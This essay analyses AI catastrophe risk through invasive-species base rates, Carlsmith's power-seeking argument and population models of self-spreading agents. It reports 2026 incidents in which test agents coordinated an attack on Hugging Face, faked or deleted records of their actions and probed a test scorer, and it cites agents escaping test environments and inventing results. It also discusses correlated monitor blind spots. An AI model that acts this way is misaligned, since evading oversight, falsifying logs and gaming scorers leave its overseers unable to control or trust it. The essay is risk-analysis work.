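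DiscoPosse's *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* (2026) compares AI to the toads that Australian sugar farmers imported to eat beetles. The toads mostly ignored the beetles, spread across the continent and poisoned native predators. The comparison fits a tool that fails and causes new problems better than it fits an agent that outcompetes people. In ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat*, the AI researcher David Krueger compares AI directly with humans, who drove other species extinct by changing their environment, and doesn't mention invasive species.

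An earlier paper, *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011), uses invasive species as a model for alien life reaching Earth. It warns that our defences would be unaccustomed to such a species, but adds that the species might occupy an unused niche without destroying anything.

The closest recent quantitative work borrows from ecology without using any rate of harm. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of *N* AI agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. In each round the agents make a joint attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds κ*N* agents on average, and a fraction μ of the existing agents drop out, for example because someone detects them or they run out of computing budget. The expected population grows when

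κ × *p*(*N*) > μ

Suppose a success adds half as many agents as there already are, and a tenth drop out each round. The population is then expected to grow only if the chance of success exceeds 20 per cent. If ten agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, their expected number shrinks by 5 per cent a round. If a hundred agents can share what they learn and succeed 30 per cent of the time, their expected number grows by 5 per cent a round, even though no individual agent is more capable. Ecologists call this kind of threshold in population size a strong Allee effect.

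The result is a reason to test agents in large groups as well as small ones. Crawley and Tanaka point to an incident in which OpenAI's agents used a message board to share vulnerabilities and coordinate attacks on outside systems. But they call their model a toy theory, and it assumes that a larger population is no easier to detect and never runs short of computers. The model also covers only whether a population becomes established and grows, not how much harm it then does.

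### Can a forecaster choose whichever analogy suits?

Some critics think writers on AI should rely much less on analogies of any kind. They object that people tend to choose comparisons for the impression they make, and that vivid ones suggest details nobody has argued for. With invasive species, writers can choose the brown tree snake if they fear AI, or the budgerigar, which spread widely in Florida and then declined, if they don't. Neither species is evidence of how an AI system will behave. The critics prefer detailed arguments about how developers build and train these systems.

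Defenders of analogies reply that forecasts about future AI systems rest on comparisons anyway. Someone who extrapolates from current chatbots assumes that later systems will resemble them, and that assumption is easier to miss than an explicit analogy.

A base rate deals with part of the objection, because it counts harmless species, such as budgerigars, as well as harmful ones, such as snakes. But the forecaster still has to choose which group to count, and the rate for predatory mammals is very different from the rate for all established species. Opponents can propose rival groups indefinitely, which forecasters call "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but thinks some groups are more plausible than others. He also thinks that listing them shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on, and his table does show this clearly.

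### Is there any suitable reference class?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no reference class, meaning a group of similar past events from which to estimate its probability. They write that past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one, and that insurers' estimates of accident risk might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers they compare. The choice of reference class is much less clear for political events, and human extinction from AI is even less like anything that has happened before. They reject animal extinction as a reference class because it gives no information about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

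This is a strong objection to treating 6.69 per cent as the risk from AI. Freitas-Groff assumes that superhuman AI is developed, so his estimate doesn't need to include the chance of that happening. But it does need to include the chance that humans lose control of AI, and the rate for invasive species doesn't measure this, because animals such as rats and cats were never under the control of the birds they ate.

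The spread of Freitas-Groff's results also supports the objection. The reference classes were supposed to improve on intuition, but his two pooled averages are as far apart as estimates in a forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, where a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one from the forecasting specialists.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on such forecasts, but not to the forecasts as research. Hickman (2024), who discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities can be useful for policy even when an event has no clear reference class. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology argues that if we had reliable news that aliens would reach Earth in 20 years, we would have good reason to prepare, even with no reference class for their arrival. This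 example shows that a missing base rate isn't evidence of safety, but not that a poor base rate is better than none.

Some readers wanted a closer comparison. One commenter on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested that humans facing AI are more like the other human species that faced *Homo sapiens* than like mammoths, because humans and AI would compete for more of the same resources. Freitas-Groff had looked into this. He thought perhaps one of the roughly 18 species in our genus, the Neanderthals, had died out because of *Homo sapiens*, which would be about 6 per cent. He left the figure out because the causes of extinction were too uncertain.

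Another commenter worries that low starting figures will create a false sense of security, since a superintelligent AI could threaten all life in ways no animal could. That is a reason to raise the figures, but it doesn't establish by how much.

### Do competing agents usually settle into coexistence?

In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue for a lower risk. He challenges the assumption that a powerful AI with different goals would subjugate or eradicate people, arguing that systems of "mutually-powerful agents" often reach other equilibria. He thinks AGI is much more likely to cooperate with humans or avoid them, and very unlikely to destroy them.

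Most established alien species have no recorded effect on native species, and competitors rarely drive each other extinct. Freitas-Groff thinks there is little empirical support for competitive exclusion, the theory that two very similar species can't coexist. This theory resembles some arguments for AI catastrophe.

But much of the argument depends on the word "mutually". Ground-nesting birds on a remote island have no power over the rats that arrive, and the island can reach a stable equilibrium after the birds are gone. To apply the argument to AI, we would need to know whether people would still have enough power to make cooperation or avoidance the better choice for the AI, and we can't learn that from the invasion record.

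## What do these rates imply for the severity term of an AI risk estimate?

Invasion rates can inform only one part of an AI risk estimate, which is how much harm follows once a misaligned system operates outside human control. They can't tell us how likely a system is to get that far. The chance of harm at or above some level *x* is

P(harm ≥ *x*) = P(a system establishes) × P(harm ≥ *x*, given that it establishes)

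If a system has a 20 per cent chance of establishing, and an established system has a 5 per cent chance of doing $1 billion of damage, the risk of that much damage is 1 per cent. The severity term is the second factor, and it has a different value for each level of harm.

To apply these rates to AI, we need to define what "established" means for software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a "rogue deployment" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) as a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An established population sustains itself, so the closest equivalent is a rogue deployment that keeps running when people try to shut it down.

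### Where severity enters Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the risk up to 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
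| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

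He rounds the result to 5 per cent and calls it unstable. His central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and low and high inputs give results from 1 to 40 per cent.

Steps 5 and 6 belong entirely to the severity term. Step 4 combines severity with the chance of losing control, because a system could seek power without doing $1 trillion of damage. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates this step as the claim that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power, with no damage figure. To use an invasion rate, a forecaster would have to split Carlsmith's 65 per cent in a similar way. For example, if the chance that a system gets out of control were 80 per cent, the chance that it then does $1 trillion of damage would be 81 per cent.

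The probabilities for steps 4 to 6 multiply to 25 per cent. Carlsmith worries that long chains of steps can bias an estimate, since people may hesitate to give any step a very high probability. As a check, he restates the argument in three steps. The last roughly corresponds to steps 4 to 6, and he gives it 20 per cent.

He gives step 5 only 40 per cent because $1 trillion in damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from the end of human control, and because people might respond effectively at that point. But he thinks a world that has already let AI systems do so much damage is in serious trouble.

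In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without saying which steps had changed. If only step 5 had changed, it would have had to rise from 40 to at least 78 per cent. In his November 2025 post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. That figure has no end date or breakdown into steps, so neither revision shows whether he now expects worse harm or only a greater chance of losing control.

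### What each invasion rate would correspond to

The 25 per cent for steps 4 to 6 describes a very different amount of harm from the 0.6 per cent of established species known to have caused a local extinction, as the closest AI equivalents show. Replacing the first figure with the second would therefore change the harm being estimated, as well as cutting the total from 5 to about 0.1 per cent.

| Rate | What the species did | Closest AI equivalent |
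|---|---|---|
| About 10% | Any recorded harm | An established system does some harm that somebody documents |
| 3.4% | Matched the costliest wood borer | A system does at least as much damage as the worst established system so far |
| 0.6% | Eliminated a native population somewhere | A system permanently eliminates one human community |
| 0.12% | Played a significant part in a global extinction | A system helps to eliminate a whole species |

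The 3.4 per cent rate depends on a list of earlier cases that includes a worst one, and no such list exists for AI. A forecaster could use the ash borer's cost as the threshold instead, but at $850 million a year the beetle would take almost 1,200 years to do $1 trillion of damage. The recorded costs of all invasive species totalled $1.288 trillion between 1970 and 2017. No single species came close to Carlsmith's threshold for step 4, so the invasion record provides no useful rate for harm on that scale.

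The severity that the 0.6 per cent rate implies for AI depends on what we treat as the equivalent of a native population. The corresponding AI harm is a terrible but local disaster if we choose a town, and much milder if we choose a company. There is no reason to expect the same rate for both.

Freitas-Groff needed the chance that one particular species dies out. The 0.12 per cent rate, which looks like the closest match to human extinction, covers the loss of any native species.

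None of the four rates corresponds to disempowerment. A bird that survives only in a fenced reserve isn't extinct, but people in the same position would be disempowered, which is the outcome in step 5. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* distinguishes extinction, near-extinction, loss of autonomy and loss of political control. It counts the first three as failures to survive, but not the fourth, in which AI systems govern but may leave people free to run their own lives. Carlsmith would probably count the fourth as disempowerment, so two forecasters who agree about what will happen could report different severities.

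A low rate at the start also doesn't imply low rates at later steps. Of the 3,515 species with a documented impact, 218 (6 per cent) have caused a local extinction. A separate source lists 44 species that played a significant part in a global extinction, equal to 20 per cent of the 218. Carlsmith's 40 per cent for step 5 is also a rate for a later step, so although it may be too high, the 0.6 per cent isn't evidence against it.

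### Why one average severity misleads

With a heavy tail, the average depends mostly on the worst possible outcome, which we know least about. Suppose every established system does at least $1 million of damage, and damage a hundred times greater is ten times rarer. The median damage is then $4 million.

If no system could do more than $1 billion of damage, the average damage would be $62 million. If the limit were $1 trillion, the average would be $2 billion, or 32 times as much. But 97 per cent of cases would be identical under both limits, so even a long record of ordinary cases would hardly help us choose between them.

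An average is also of little use when one possible outcome would prevent any further ones. An insurer can pay for a rare, expensive fire with premiums from thousands of houses that don't burn, but no number of harmless outcomes could make up for human extinction.

It is more informative to give the chance of reaching or exceeding each level of harm. Aukema and colleagues did this for one level when they estimated the chance that a new borer would cost at least as much as the ash borer. Carlsmith's last three steps can be rewritten in the same form, assuming that the first three have happened:

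| Harm at least this bad | Chance |
|---|---|
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Permanent disempowerment of nearly all people | 26% |
| Existential catastrophe | 25% |

This makes it easier to see where people disagree. Someone who accepts the top row but thinks people would recover from a $1 trillion disaster would change only the lower two rows. The table leaves out harms below $1 trillion, which are the only kind that invasion rates describe.

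Money, deaths and loss of control should go in separate tables, because there is no obvious way to convert one into another. Aukema and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they estimated five types of cost. They kept the types separate and warned against adding them, because the sum would count some losses twice. For example, a house with dying trees loses value partly because the buyer will have to pay to remove the trees.

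### How a small rate grows with repetition

Even a low rate of severe harm per establishment can produce a high overall risk if many systems establish. For *n* independent establishments, each with probability *p* of severe harm, the chance of at least one severe case is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the formula from the borer forecast.

| Rate per establishment | At least one in 10 | At least one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
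| 0.12% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 0.6% | 6% | 45% |
| 3.4% | 29% | 97% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

Across the credible interval for the 3.4 per cent rate, the chance that at least one species causes major harm ranges from 4 to 53 per cent for ten establishments and from 35 to 99.9 per cent for a hundred.

Carlsmith's probabilities cover the combined effect of every deployed system, while invasion rates are per species, so comparing them also depends on how many systems establish. If one system has to do all of the $1 trillion of damage, his 65 per cent corresponds to a rate of 10 per cent per establishment with ten establishments, but only 1 per cent with a hundred. A forecaster could therefore agree with his 65 per cent and still expect 99 out of 100 established systems to do far less damage.

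The table covers only systems that become established. If 100 systems escape and people shut down 90 of them within a day, the column for 10 applies.

### Copies of one model are not independent

Counting every copy of an AI model as a separate establishment would make the formula's result badly misleading. Copies have the same training and, at least at first, the same abilities and tendencies. If one copy would do severe harm, the others probably would too.

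Suppose that whether a system does severe harm depends entirely on which model it is, and that 0.6 per cent of models would do it. A hundred established copies of one model then have a 0.6 per cent chance of including a severe case, whereas a hundred independent cases would have a 45 per cent chance. For 20 copies each of five unrelated models, the chance is 3 per cent.

This doesn't make copies safer overall, because the expected number of severe cases is 0.6 in every version of the example. Independent systems have a fairly high chance of producing one or two severe cases, while copies of one model have a small chance of producing a hundred at once. That could be far worse than a hundred spread over many years.

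Real copies would fall between these extremes, because their circumstances differ. A copy with access to a bank's computers could do more damage than one on a hobbyist's laptop, just as the yellow crazy ant does severe harm only in some places. Different models aren't fully independent either, since developers use similar methods and data.

Copies can also work together. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others.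 In the formula, this counts as one event with 1,200 participants, just as a biologist would count 1,200 rats landing from one ship as one introduction.

The same problem affects safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues compare protections against AI to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and note that safety depends on whether the holes line up. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions. Together they miss 1 per cent if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent if they have the same blind spots. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the US Senate that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). A monitor and an agent that are copies of one model are especially likely to have the same blind spots.

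### Differences that change how often harm is severe

Alien species don't plan, but a power-seeking AI system would try to defeat the people containing it. Carlsmith contrasts such systems with a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid being cleaned up. Even without planning, the emerald ash borer spread beyond its quarantine.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in the July attack had researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts examined contained faked entries, all on a small scale. Control efforts hold down the measured rates for invasive species, and they would work less well against an opponent that falsifies the evidence. This is a good reason to expect a higher rate of severe harm from established AI systems than from established species.

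But planning is dangerous only if the system's goals give it a reason to keep seeking power. An agent that wants a high score on one test may have no use for power once the test is over. Carlsmith lists short time horizons and limited abilities among the reasons power-seeking systems might cause less than $1 trillion of damage.

Deliberate design, by contrast, is a reason to lower the severity estimate. Chimpanzees had no control over the evolution of humans, as Carlsmith notes, while people can shape many aspects of how they build AI. Developers can try to design a system to be safe, which no one did for invasive species such as the brown tree snake, and they can test it and decide not to release it.

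This advantage mostly helps keep systems from establishing, and it can even raise the severity term. Suppose developers build 100 misaligned systems, 10 of which could do severe harm and are good at hiding it. Testing catches 80 of the 90 clumsier systems but only 2 of the 10 dangerous ones. If all the others establish, 8 of those 18 can do severe harm, or 44 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without testing. Testing still reduces the overall risk, because 8 dangerous systems establish instead of 10.

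Human responses should also lower the rate, because people can pass laws against dangerous AI systems or try to switch them off, options that native birds don't have against rats. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people could use an AI accident to win support for a ban on more powerful systems. They say this would be difficult because people may not agree that AI is an existential threat, each developer has strong reasons to continue, and a ban works only if everyone keeps to it. They also think that people's plans to control AI are one reason to expect its goals to conflict with ours, so some responses could provoke the conflict they are meant to prevent.

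A forecaster who starts from an invasion rate shouldn't subtract the whole effect of human response, because the measured rate already reflects quarantines and eradications. The forecaster should adjust only for the difference between our response to AI and our response to invasive species. That difference could raise or lower the estimate, because people have more reason to stop a dangerous AI system than an invasive species but less time to do it. Krishnan reports that Painter warned the senators that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible.

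### Differences that change the worst case

Fast copying mainly raises the maximum harm. In the formula that multiplies range, abundance and effect per individual, software can increase its range and abundance as quickly as it can find computers to run on, without the decades-long lag seen in some alien plants. The rate of major harm may rise too, because people have less time to react before harm becomes severe.

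AI systems don't need to be cleverer than people to be dangerous if there are enough copies of them. Cappelen and colleagues describe a danger that others have called "supernumerosity", in which millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities control large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) forecasts that companies that automate AI research will run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He puts the chance of such automation by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent.

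Oceans or mountain ranges eventually stop most invasive species. An AI system could reach most of the world's computers through shared networks, and humanity has no other planet from which to recover. The lack of such barriers may not make severe harm more frequent, but it removes a limit on how far the harm can spread.

Yet the species that invaders drive extinct usually live on islands, and invaders rarely eliminate a widespread mainland species. With billions of people spread across every inhabited continent, humanity is much more like the mainland species in this respect. Because we share networks, we could more easily lose control everywhere at once than go extinct.

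An AI system's dependence on people lowers the maximum harm it could do. Rats can live off whatever they find on an island, but an AI system needs electricity, working computers and replacement parts. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the chips for training large models are scarce and extremely difficult to manufacture, and that governments might be able to monitor them. A system that killed the workers who run power stations would soon lose its own electricity, unless it had machines to do their work.

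This limit applies to extinction much more than to disempowerment. A system that depends on power stations needs people to work in them, but doesn't need those people to be in charge. The limit could also disappear as robots and other AI systems take over the work, so it is more useful in a forecast for the next few years than in one that runs to 2070.

### What the 2026 incidents show so far

AI agents did limited harm in the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, and in none of the incidents described here did a system establish itself. In the July attack, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, adds that the activity went unnoticed for days and also affected a customer of a second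 company, Modal.

Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion. Even if the attack had destroyed the company, the lost value would have been just over 1 per cent of the damage in Carlsmith's step 4, though customers could have suffered further losses. Reuters also reports breaches by agents from Anthropic and Meta, and signs that the full extent of the hacks may not yet be known.

The July agents didn't sustain themselves. OpenAI had launched them as part of a cybersecurity test, and the attack subsided after many of their runs ended on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended at once, but an established system would have continued. The agents also seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to gain lasting control. They were like the single fox on Garden Island, which did harm without founding a population.

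This fits METR's assessment from February and March 2026 that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. METR expected the plausible robustness of these deployments to increase substantially in the following months, so its conclusion may already be out of date.

METR's report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from test environments, and others invented results or hid what they had done. OpenAI has since disclosed six more incidents under a new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

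These counts can't give us a severity rate, because the denominator should be the number of established systems, and none have been reported. Even if all 44 had been independent establishments, the absence of a catastrophe among them would be weak evidence of safety, because with a true rate of 6.6 per cent there would still be a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none. The list also depends on what companies notice and choose to share. METR's president told senators that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed from AI systems (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

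We may learn more from the incidents about how people respond. Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots before any really high-impact failure, and his step 4 requires that people fail to respond to them adequately. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators of the July attack calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers, while the White House and the industry preferred voluntary commitments. Krishnan reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.
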